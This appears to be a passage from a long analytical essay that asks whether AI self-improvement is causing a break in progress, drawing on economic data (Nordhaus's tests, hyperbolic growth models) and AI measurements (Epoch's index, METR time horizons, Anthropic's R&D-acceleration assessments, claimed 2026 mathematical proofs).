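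Feedback below the threshold can still change the pace of progress. In the economists' model, if outside inputs to research grow at a steady rate, feedback at half the threshold strength eventually doubles the rate of progress those inputs would produce alone. A rise from almost no feedback to that level would therefore bring a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and so a discontinuity, without runaway growth. The faster pace would continue only while companies kept adding researchers and chips.

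## Historical and economic data: is growth heading for a break?

If self-improving machines ever speed up progress as a whole, the change should appear in broad measures such as output and productivity. To look for it in advance, some forecasters fit a curve to a long historical series and extend it. William Nordhaus instead worked out which economic statistics should move before a break, and checked whether they were moving.

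### Henry Adams and the coal curve

The American historian Henry Adams tried the first method in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured progress by coal and estimated that the power people got from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower that could carry a passenger across the ocean in 1905. He halved this figure every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He saw no reason for the doubling to stop, and expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

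Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as a forerunner of the singularity movement and report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. The phrase and the date come from a later essay, from 1909, reprinted in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, in which he uses a different rule to get his dates. He divides history into phases and assumes that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase should last about seventeen and a half years and the "ethereal" phase after it about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He gives 2025 as an alternative date, in case the mechanical phase lasts a century longer.

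Adams offered no evidence for the square-root rule and invited physicists to try other values. The coal rule is easier to check. If the power from coal had doubled every ten years, it would have grown about four thousandfold between 1900 and 2020. World coal production rose roughly tenfold, and engines did not improve nearly enough to make up the difference.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Ray Kurzweil's version is more careful because he accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over and builds on it. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, which together form one exponential curve. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

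A cascade of S-curves adds up to an exponential if each new technology multiplies performance by the same factor after the same interval. If the intervals shrink, growth is faster than exponential. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the whole cascade is one large S-curve. The law is therefore partly a claim about future inventions.

The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, answers that such trends always level off, and that people mistake the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. He has argued that innovation was already slowing by the late 2010s. But it is hard to predict where a curve will flatten, as one of his own forecasts shows. He fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and got a ceiling of about 72 per cent, but the figure later passed 90 per cent. Modis was right that there would be a ceiling, since use cannot exceed 100 per cent, but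 he mistook a temporary slowdown for the end of growth.

Early data cannot settle the argument, for a reason that follows from the formula for the standard S-curve. Let L be the ceiling, and let E be the exponential curve that growth would follow without one. The S-curve is then

y = E / (1 + E/L)

This falls short of the exponential by the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by 1 per cent. The table shows a quantity that starts at about 1 and at first doubles every year.

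| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

If the measurements are accurate only to within 5 per cent, nobody can tell the three curves apart in year 5, but by year 15 they differ by a factor of more than thirty. Waiting for a slowdown would not fully settle which curve growth is following, because the slowdown might mark the ceiling or just a gap before the next technology.

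Kurzweil once attached a number to his law, writing in a 2001 essay that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this figure with the record from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay.

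### Population, output and the hyperbola

An exponential curve has no break, so the better statistical argument for a break is that population and output seem to have grown faster than exponentially over thousands of years.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered estimates of world population over about two thousand years, and found that these closely followed the formula

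N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It doubles whenever the time left halves. The doubling that starts in 1027 therefore takes about 500 years, the next about 250 and the one after that about 125, and the formula reaches infinity on the date in the title. For the start of 2026 it gives about 200 billion people. The world had a little over 8 billion.

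The trend broke much earlier than the population totals suggest. World population stayed slightly ahead of the formula's predictions into the 1990s, but its growth rate peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula predicted a rate of 2.7 per cent by 1990. Anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the change for about thirty years. A break towards faster growth would also appear later in the totals, so forecasters should watch growth rates.

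In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea, and better techniques feed more people. If ideas arrive in proportion to the population, and the population grows as fast as the food supply allows, then its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which produces a hyperbola. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger regions, which could support more people, had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This comparison is better evidence than a curve that fits the population data well, because it doesn't depend on the curve. But it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in other ways, such as their available crops and animals.

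Kremer's loop stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output then no longer produced extra people. People who still expect a break in growth can argue that AI would restore the loop, since companies could spend the extra output on machines that do research. They may be right, but their argument depends on how productive those machines would be, which we can't learn from a hyperbola fitted to human populations.

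In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to about twelve thousand years of world output. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He took the result as a sign that steady growth is less secure than it looks, though he did not think output could become infinite.

Recent growth fits any such hyperbolic curve poorly. The world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has doubled roughly three times since. On a fairly mild hyperbola, where the growth rate rises by two-fifths with every doubling, growth would now be almost 14 per cent a year, but it is about 3 per cent. The shocks in Roodman's model can account for a bad decade, but they do not allow for the tendency of slow periods to persist. A model that did would probably put the singularity decades later.

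The early data are also weak. For most of those twelve thousand years nobody counted the world's population, let alone its output. Researchers estimate output by multiplying the estimated population by a guess at what each person needed to survive. The case for a hyperbola depends heavily on how slowly the ancient world grew, and we know least about that period.

Data this rough fit other shapes just as well. The economist Robin Hanson describes growth as a series of exponential stages. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If superhuman machines bring another speedup of similar size, he argues, the economy could double every few months or even every week. Two earlier speedups are very little to extrapolate from. But the difference in shape matters, because hyperbolic growth should speed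 up visibly before the break, while growth in stages may not.

### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, revised 2017, journal article 2021) examines what would have to be true of the economy for cheap computing to cause runaway growth. Nordhaus starts from the point that fast progress in computers does not necessarily affect growth in the economy as a whole. People need goods such as food that information can't replace, and producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

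What matters is how easily information can replace the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more of the cheaper capital that its share of total costs rises. If it is below 1, the share falls even though they use more of it. The growth of output is

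capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

where effective capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity. The shares decide which of the two growth rates dominates.

Suppose that effective capital grows by 10 per cent a year, the amount of labour is fixed, and capital's share starts at one third. Output then grows by about 3.3 per cent a year at first. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share reaches about 79 per cent after a century, and growth rises to 7.9 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, neither changes. With an elasticity of 0.8, the share falls to 4 per cent over the same period, and growth falls to 0.4 per cent. The machines improve just as fast in all three cases, but in the last, nearly all spending goes to the labour that they can't replace.

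Growth in this example can never exceed 10 per cent, because effective capital grows at a fixed rate. In Nordhaus's own simulation, the quality of capital improves by 10 per cent a year, and people also invest a constant fraction of output in new capital. The elasticity is again 1.25. As capital takes over production, this investment adds capital, which raises output and so allows more investment. Nordhaus finds that growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income.

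Output in this simulation is still finite at every date, but its growth rate rises without limit. Nordhaus therefore uses a practical threshold, defining the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year.

Nordhaus answers the objection that energy and materials would run out first by arguing that the inputs needed for each unit of output can fall as fast as output rises. His example is ENIAC, an early computer, which used about 55 watts for each operation per second. A modern desktop computer uses roughly one ten-trillionth as much. His argument is strong for computing but weaker for the rest of the economy, because the energy needed to heat a house or make a tonne of steel has not fallen nearly as far.

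Nordhaus also considers whether consumers could produce a similar acceleration by spending a growing share of their money on goods that rapidly get cheaper. This could raise growth at most to the rate of the fastest-growing sector. In American data from 1929 to 2012, however, sectors with falling relative prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

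### The tests and their results

Nordhaus used the supply side of the model to derive signs that should appear in American data before a singularity. The first six rows of the table give the tests in the 2017 revision, and the last two come from the earlier version.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | 1.08 for 1948–2014 in one specification, 0.66 in another that allows for a trend | Ambiguous |
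| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Passed, about a century away |
| Capital stock rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.5 per cent a year in 1960–90 and 0.2 per cent in 2000–12 | Failed |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Software rose from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent between 1990 and 2012, while computers slipped from 0.7 to 0.5 | Passed, more than a century away |
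| Hidden progress in computing, visible as fast productivity growth in the industries that use it | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Failed |
| Capital goods getting cheaper ever faster | Slow declines outside computing | Failed |
| Accelerating wages | Growth in private business fell from 2.6 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.5 per cent in 2000–13 | Failed |

The number of tests depends on the version and who is counting. The technology site Futurism counted seven indicators, two of which pointed to a singularity. Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, counted six predictions, four of them rejected, and treated the elasticity separately. The 2017 revision dropped the tests for capital prices and wages and added one for hidden progress, for a total of six, although one sentence gives the number as five. The conclusion is the same in each count, because only the same two tests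 succeed and both put the singularity about a century or more away.

Productivity is the most direct of the tests, because a singularity is supposed to bring faster growth. Capital's share is harder to interpret. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), much of the measured rise may reflect housing and firms' markups over their costs, neither of which has much to do with machines replacing workers. The same paper describes the elasticity as contested and expresses doubt that it is a stable property of the economy. The century-long waits come from extending recent trends in a straight line, which assumes no acceleration. They show how far today's economy is from the threshold but do not forecast when it will reach it.

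Kurzweil answers the productivity figures differently, arguing that official output leaves out most of the value of digital goods, many of which are free. FAI quotes his estimate that Facebook gave Americans $287 billion of value in 2020, based on pricing their time on it at the minimum wage. This is about 1.4 per cent of that year's output. If all of it had appeared within ten years, counting it would have raised annual growth by less than 0.15 percentage points. Kurzweil puts the value of all social media at over $1 trillion a year, or about 5 per cent of output, but even this would add only half a percentage point to annual growth over a decade.

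Nordhaus reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, though he makes an arithmetic error. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 per cent of output. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, he writes, they would underestimate it in the whole economy by 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.25, which is significant when measured productivity grows by only 1 per cent a year, but still far too small to hide a singularity.

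### What more recent data add

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before the present AI boom. For some of his tests there are figures from 2025.

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity, measured as output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. But over the four quarters up to then it rose by 1.9 per cent, slightly less than its average since the Second World War. This measure also rises when workers simply get more equipment, so it is more generous than the one Nordhaus used, yet productivity growth still fails his test.

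Capital's share of income has kept rising. The Bureau put labour's share in the non-farm business sector at 53.8 per cent in the same quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947, which leaves about 46 per cent for everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when capital's share reaches 80 per cent. If the share rose by 0.47 points a year, the pace he used for his projection, it would reach that level in the late 2090s. He projected 2100, so the AI boom has barely changed the projected date.

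Investment has changed most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computers, related equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025, or some $1.2 trillion a year, but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The total includes much ordinary office technology, so it is an upper limit on investment in AI. The 92 per cent figure also overstates the contribution to growth, because companies imported much of the equipment, and imports do not add to domestic output. More importantly, building a data centre raises output in the year of construction even if its computers never do anything useful, whereas a singularity depends on what those computers go on to produce.

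The boom brings information capital only slightly closer to passing its test. American firms and households put about 17 or 18 per cent of output into private fixed investment, so this equipment and software accounts for less than a quarter of that investment. Computers also wear out sooner than buildings, so if investment stayed at these proportions, their share of the capital stock would settle well below a quarter, far short of the dominance that the model requires.

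The price of computing shows no sign of a break. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so its cost falls by just under 30 per cent a year. The measures differ, but hardware is not getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. Buyers' response to falling prices has changed, however. Between 2000 and 2015, computers' share of capital fell as they became cheaper, and Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of substitution of 0.60. In the AI boom, companies are spending a growing share of their investment on computing, as they would if the elasticity were above 1. But they are also buying in the hope of future revenue, so we can't yet tell how much of the increase is real substitution.

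None of these figures suggests that growth has already left its old range. As a simple yardstick for the next few years, FAI fitted a basic statistical model to quarterly growth since the end of 2020 and calculated the range in which 99 per cent of future quarters should fall. Annualised growth of 5 per cent in a quarter would be within that range, but 10 per cent would be far outside it. Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which would show up clearly in the data. A single quarter of 10 per cent would still need checking, since a rebound from a recession or a war can also produce one.

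### Could the tests miss a sudden break?

Hanson accepts that Nordhaus's model fails its tests, and thinks it sets a good standard for others. But he points out that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model of a singularity that some of the tests would miss. In Nordhaus's model, machines improve at a fixed rate for reasons outside the economy, whereas here they improve because production generates data, which make capital more productive and so increase production. Neither data nor capital could sustain runaway growth alone, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. The model also doesn't require an overall elasticity above 1. Capital and labour may complement each other for now, because different tasks have to be done together, but within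 each task a machine can replace a worker completely. As machines improve, substitution within tasks comes to outweigh the complementarity between them, so an elasticity of 0.7 measured today would not rule out a singularity. The result is a theorem about an imagined economy, so it doesn't by itself make a singularity more likely, but it weakens the first test.

Nordhaus himself gives a reason to expect little warning. He notes that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If every product takes ten equally long tasks, and machines take over one of them every ten years at no cost, output per worker rises by a ninth in the first decade, or about 1.1 per cent a year. In the fifth decade, which ends with machines doing half the tasks, it grows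 by 1.8 per cent a year, a normal rate for a rich country. Growth reaches 4 per cent a year in the eighth decade and 7 per cent in the ninth. In the tenth, machines take over the last task, and labour no longer limits output.

An economist who ran the productivity test halfway through would find nothing unusual and might conclude that the singularity was not near. This would be correct if automation continued at the same pace, since the last task would not be automated for another fifty years. But if machines then began to take over a task every year, they would take over the last one within five years, and output per worker would rise by 25 per cent in the first year. The test measures how much automation is raising productivity now, but not whether automation is about to speed up. Nordhaus believes that a takeover by capital would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. In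 this example, a jump in the pace halfway through would give a clear warning, but people would have only five years to prepare rather than decades.

Such a jump would require machines to do physical work as well as office work, and firms to adopt them almost at once. The figures for 2025 show no sign that this has begun. They are strong evidence against the claim that the economy has already entered a singularity, and moderate evidence against a gradual approach over the next few decades. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden break that starts inside the AI laboratories, because a laboratory could automate most of its own research before national productivity changed noticeably.

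## Measurements of AI: has progress sped up?

If progress in AI laboratories is accelerating, the test scores of successive models should show it before national statistics do. But "faster progress" can mean three things, and the hypothesis of a runaway process predicts only one of them.

Suppose the best model's score on some scale has been rising by 8 points a year. If a new method adds 20 points within a month and the score then goes back to gaining 8 a year, that is a jump in level. If the score starts to gain 16 points a year and stays at that pace, that is a single change of rate. If it gains 8 points in one year, 16 in the next and 32 in the year after, the rate keeps rising. A jump and a single change of rate are both discontinuities, but a one-off invention can cause either. When r is above 1, the returns model predicts a rate that keeps rising. To detect this, researchers need at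 least two periods after the first speedup, because one faster period fits a single change of rate just as well.

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers measure a jump by calculating how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, then subtracting the years that actually passed. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a 95-year discontinuity. They call a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. After two surprisingly fast steps in a row, they usually start a new trend. The method therefore detects jumps, but a lasting change of rate soon becomes the trend against which they judge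 later progress.

### The capabilities index

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run trends because models usually reach the top of its scale within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch's capabilities index combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so researchers can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. The index's points have no natural unit, but if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a straight line on the index already represents exponential improvement.

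According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch later estimated, using data up to September 2026, that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. So the pace nearly doubled once and then stayed roughly constant for about two years.

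This speed-up falls far short of a ten-year discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. At the old rate of 8 points a year, a single model would have to score at least 80 points above the trend to qualify. The index rose by only 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The faster pace has put the best models about two years ahead of the old trend. That trend is also uncertain, because Epoch's series starts in December 2021 and Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023.

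The choice of endpoints can create the appearance of a second acceleration. Epoch AI's tables give OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 167. The index gained 7.3 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, or about 11 points a year, and 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year. But both slopes depend on GPT-5's score. If it were 152, both would be about 14 points a year, with no acceleration. If it were 148, the pace would have more than doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 18. Errors of this size are quite possible. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

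A better method is to use all the data and test how well different curves predict scores they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports such a test, done in April, of eight curves ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, compared its predictions with later results, then moved the point forward and repeated the process. They did this for the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematical benchmarks, and a programming test called WeirdML.

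Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across the three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On each measure alone, though, several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The result favours a single change of rate but does not rule out a rate that keeps rising. Epoch has cautioned that real accelerations may be more gradual than the breaks its earlier methods looked for.

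WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did show one mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

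### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit than the capabilities index. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A single drop in the doubling time around 2024 would produce successively shorter figures like these, because all three periods end with the same models and the periods that start later include fewer of the slow years. The figures therefore don't establish that the doubling time has kept shrinking. Epoch AI finds a single acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024.

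Separate periods avoid this problem. The table uses rounded horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Period | Growth of the horizon | Time between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3 months |

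The estimated doubling time gets shorter in each period, as it would in a runaway process. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon is 5 hours, the last doubling time is about eight months, longer than either of the others. If it is 66 hours, the last doubling time is about six weeks. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

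The measurement becomes less reliable as models improve. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, leaving little evidence of where its abilities end. When a model solves nearly everything, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks, and one or two lucky results can change the estimate by many hours. Globaia gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR regards values above 16 hours as less reliable. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether the horizon has since kept to its earlier trend.

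The trend can also depend on the success rate used to measure it. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that at 80 per cent it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. In an automated research project with ten steps that must all succeed and nobody to correct mistakes, an agent that succeeds at each step half the time finishes about one project in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step, it finishes about one in nine.

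### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

The most dramatic gains of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but AI models at first could not. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score at its release in March was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September. The best score rose by about 7 percentage points a month up to July and by 24 points a month after that, so the pace of progress seems to have more than tripled.

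However, percentage points are misleading on a scale that ends at 100. If ability rises steadily, the score barely moves while nearly every puzzle is too hard, climbs quickly once many are within reach, and slows again when few are left. One way to correct for this is to treat the score as a chance of success and convert it into odds. A score of 0.5 per cent means odds of 1 to 199, 30.2 per cent means about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7 per cent means about 1.7 to 1. The odds multiplied by about 3.0 a month up to July and by about 2.7 a month from July to September. By this measure, the pace slowed slightly, although it appeared to triple in percentage points.

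Three scores from two companies are not enough to establish that ability rose steadily, and odds are not the only reasonable scale. But the same data can show an acceleration on one scale and none on another, so the jump in the published score is weak evidence of a break in progress.

The software around a model can also cause a leap in scores. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the same day with another setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps available as it works. The second figure is useful for judging what Astra can do, but a chart that compared it with earlier results from the standard setup would count the 37-point difference between the setups as progress over time.

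### Has AI sped up its own development?

Researchers can't tell from the scores why models improve, so they have also tried to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. According to the index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. If these models rate work by similar models too generously, the index overstates Claude's share, and if newer models are more generous than older ones, it also overstates the growth.

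Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would not measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would still take 74 per cent as long as before, a speedup of 1.35 times. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking results. At that point, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of the pace. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), its August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

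OpenAI's evidence is mixed. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the rise in benchmark scores had not yet brought a similar rise in the abilities that the feedback loop needs most. This counts against an explosion already under way in the summer of 2026, but is less informative about how much time people saved by using AI as an assistant.

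An outside investigation has since provided stronger evidence of a speedup. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

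That interval does not account for every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

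The result also depends on which models are included. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. Both accounts include some change of rate, but they differ on its size.

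The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, with the first reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole did not reach four times its original pace. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, which would also explain how its pace could double while the best score in the industry kept rising at roughly the same rate.

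METR thinks AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If acceleration means the increase over the old pace, AI's share alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But if nostalgebraist is right, much of this increase came from a method that Anthropic could have adopted without AI's help.

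Employees' own estimates can't settle whether progress has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even a true twelvefold gain need not speed up research much. If it applied to half of the work and the other half took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

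Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

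Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. The company may count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

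People who have seen similar evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements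 are compatible, but the second is largely a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence for others to assess it.

A doubled pace would be an important discontinuity, but it would not show runaway acceleration. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, feedback at half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration also eventually doubles the pace. To distinguish such limited feedback from runaway acceleration, researchers would have to see whether Anthropic's pace settles at its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024, or keeps rising as better models take over more of the research. A few new models will not be enough, since successive estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 times the old rate both fall within METR's interval.

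Anthropic's plans may complicate the comparison. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company has moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January to improve security and alignment, so a lull in 2027 might reflect this delay rather than weak feedback. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay published on 30 November, in which he also wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor.

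### The mathematical results of late 2026

Progress has been more visible in mathematics than in any index. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and in October it published hundreds more manuscripts. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) takes the pattern of these results as a sign that the singularity has begun.

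Checking has not kept up with the announcements. The table gives the status of the main claims in late November.

| Claim | Made by | What others had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Many consider it credible, but it has no formal recognition |
| An upper bound of 2.25, down from about 2.37, on the exponent that governs the cost of multiplying large matrices | OpenAI | Independent mathematicians wrote up the argument and extended it |
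| Six papers, including one on factoring whole numbers | Google | No outside expert had checked any of them |
| Proof that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Rival claims, posted five hours apart |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | First checks of the computer code passed, but the full check was still running |

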